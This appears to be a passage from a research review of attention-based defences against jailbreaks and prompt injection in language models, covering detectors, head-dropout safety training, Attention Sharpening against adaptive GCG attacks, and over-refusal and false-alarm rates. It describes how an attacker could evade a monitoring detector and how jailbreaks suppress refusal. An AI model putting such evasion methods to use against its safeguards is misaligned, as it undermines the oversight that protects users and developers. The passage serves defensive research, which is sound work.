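A detector can use lost attention as a signal as long as the loss reliably accompanies attacks, even if it isn't what makes them work. The detector in Attention Tracker, the prompt-injection study discussed earlier, monitors a few selected heads and raises an alarm when they attend too little to the original instruction. It needs access to the attention weights but doesn't change them.

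An attacker who knew which heads the detector monitors could search for an injection that keeps their attention on the instruction. If the model still switched tasks, that would show that an injection can succeed without loss of attention in those heads.

Yin and colleagues built a detector on the finding that some internal signals of harm remain after a successful jailbreak. They select parts of the model whose activity differs clearly between harmless and harmful requests, combine the strongest signals in a prompt, and flag the prompt if the combined signal exceeds a threshold. The detector uses a wider set of components than the heads they had classified as suppressed or persistent. It requires no training and only one pass through the model, but it needs access to the model's activations.

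Tests of the detector used ten datasets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. The score was macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The detector averaged 0.888 with Llama 3-8B's activations but only 0.752 with Llama 2-7B's. WildGuard, a model trained specifically for this kind of moderation, scored 0.880.

The gap between the detector and the model's own refusals is wider on prompts designed to get around safety training. On one such dataset, the detector scored 0.976 with a small Gemma model, while using the model's refusals to flag harmful prompts scored 0.270. Information about harm was evidently still present in many cases where the model didn't refuse, which suggests that jailbreaks don't have to hide the request from the model completely.

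Yin and colleagues found that the persistent heads respond strongly to words the attacker adds, so part of the detector's signal may come from the style of a jailbreak. Harmless requests written in that style are the most likely to trigger it by mistake.

### Spreading refusal over more heads

Huang and colleagues found that refusal in Llama models depends on a small share of attention heads. They propose switching heads off at random during safety training, so the model can't learn to rely on the same few. They report that the resulting models resist jailbreaks better and remain useful for ordinary tasks.

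Spreading refusal across more heads would help if attacks worked by disabling a few refusal heads, since an attacker would have to disable many more. It would help less against an attack that draws attention away from the request throughout the model, as GCG did in Hu and colleagues' measurements. Refusal may still fail if most of the heads it depends on barely attend to the request.

Comparing attention before and after the training would show which of these explanations fits. If the retrained model refuses even though the request loses just as much attention, the new heads have made refusal less sensitive to the loss. If the request loses less attention, the training has also changed how the heads respond to the attack text.

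The retrained model also needs to be tested with new attacks, because a suffix that GCG found for the original model may fail after any substantial retraining, whether or not the training spread refusal across more heads.

### Attackers who adapt, and harmless requests that look dangerous

A defence can look strong because the attacks in the test were designed for an undefended model. The defences with published figures above differ in how far their main tests deal with this:

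| Defence | Attack used in the test | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| InstABoost | Constructed suffixes, on a one-layer model | Attention logits and the instruction's location |
| Hijacking suppression | GCG suffixes made in advance | Contributions of individual heads |
| Attention Sharpening | Existing jailbreaks, then GCG run against the defence | Attention logits |
| Yin and colleagues' detector | Existing collections of prompts | Internal activations |

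In the adaptive test of Attention Sharpening, Hu and colleagues let GCG search for suffixes while the defence was active. GCG's average success rate was 42% without sharpening, 34% at *T* = 0.4 and 23% at *T* = 0.2. Most of the improvement came from models that were easy to attack. The success rate fell from 63% to 11% on Qwen2.5, but only from 11% to 9% on Llama 3.1.

GCG uses gradients to choose its tokens, though, and sharpening attention can make those gradients less informative. Once one token has nearly all the attention, small changes to the attention logits hardly affect the output, so the search may have missed suffixes that work. Attacks that don't use gradients could test this. The strongest setting also made ordinary replies worse, so developers might not want to use it.

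Ordinary questions only partly measure how much a defence reduces a model's usefulness. Few questions in AlpacaEval or MMLU look dangerous, so a model could keep its scores on both while refusing to explain how to kill a frozen program on a laptop. Defences that strengthen a refusal rule, or make a model more sensitive to alarming words, are most likely to cause mistakes on this kind of request. Measuring this over-refusal requires testing harmless prompts that sound dangerous, with the defence set to the same strength that stopped the attacks.

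The share of a detector's flags that are false alarms also depends on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose a detector catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, which would give a macro-F1 of 0.90 on a balanced dataset. If one request in a hundred is harmful, then out of 10,000 requests it will flag 90 harmful ones and 990 harmless ones. A service that refused every flagged request would refuse eleven harmless requests for every harmful one.
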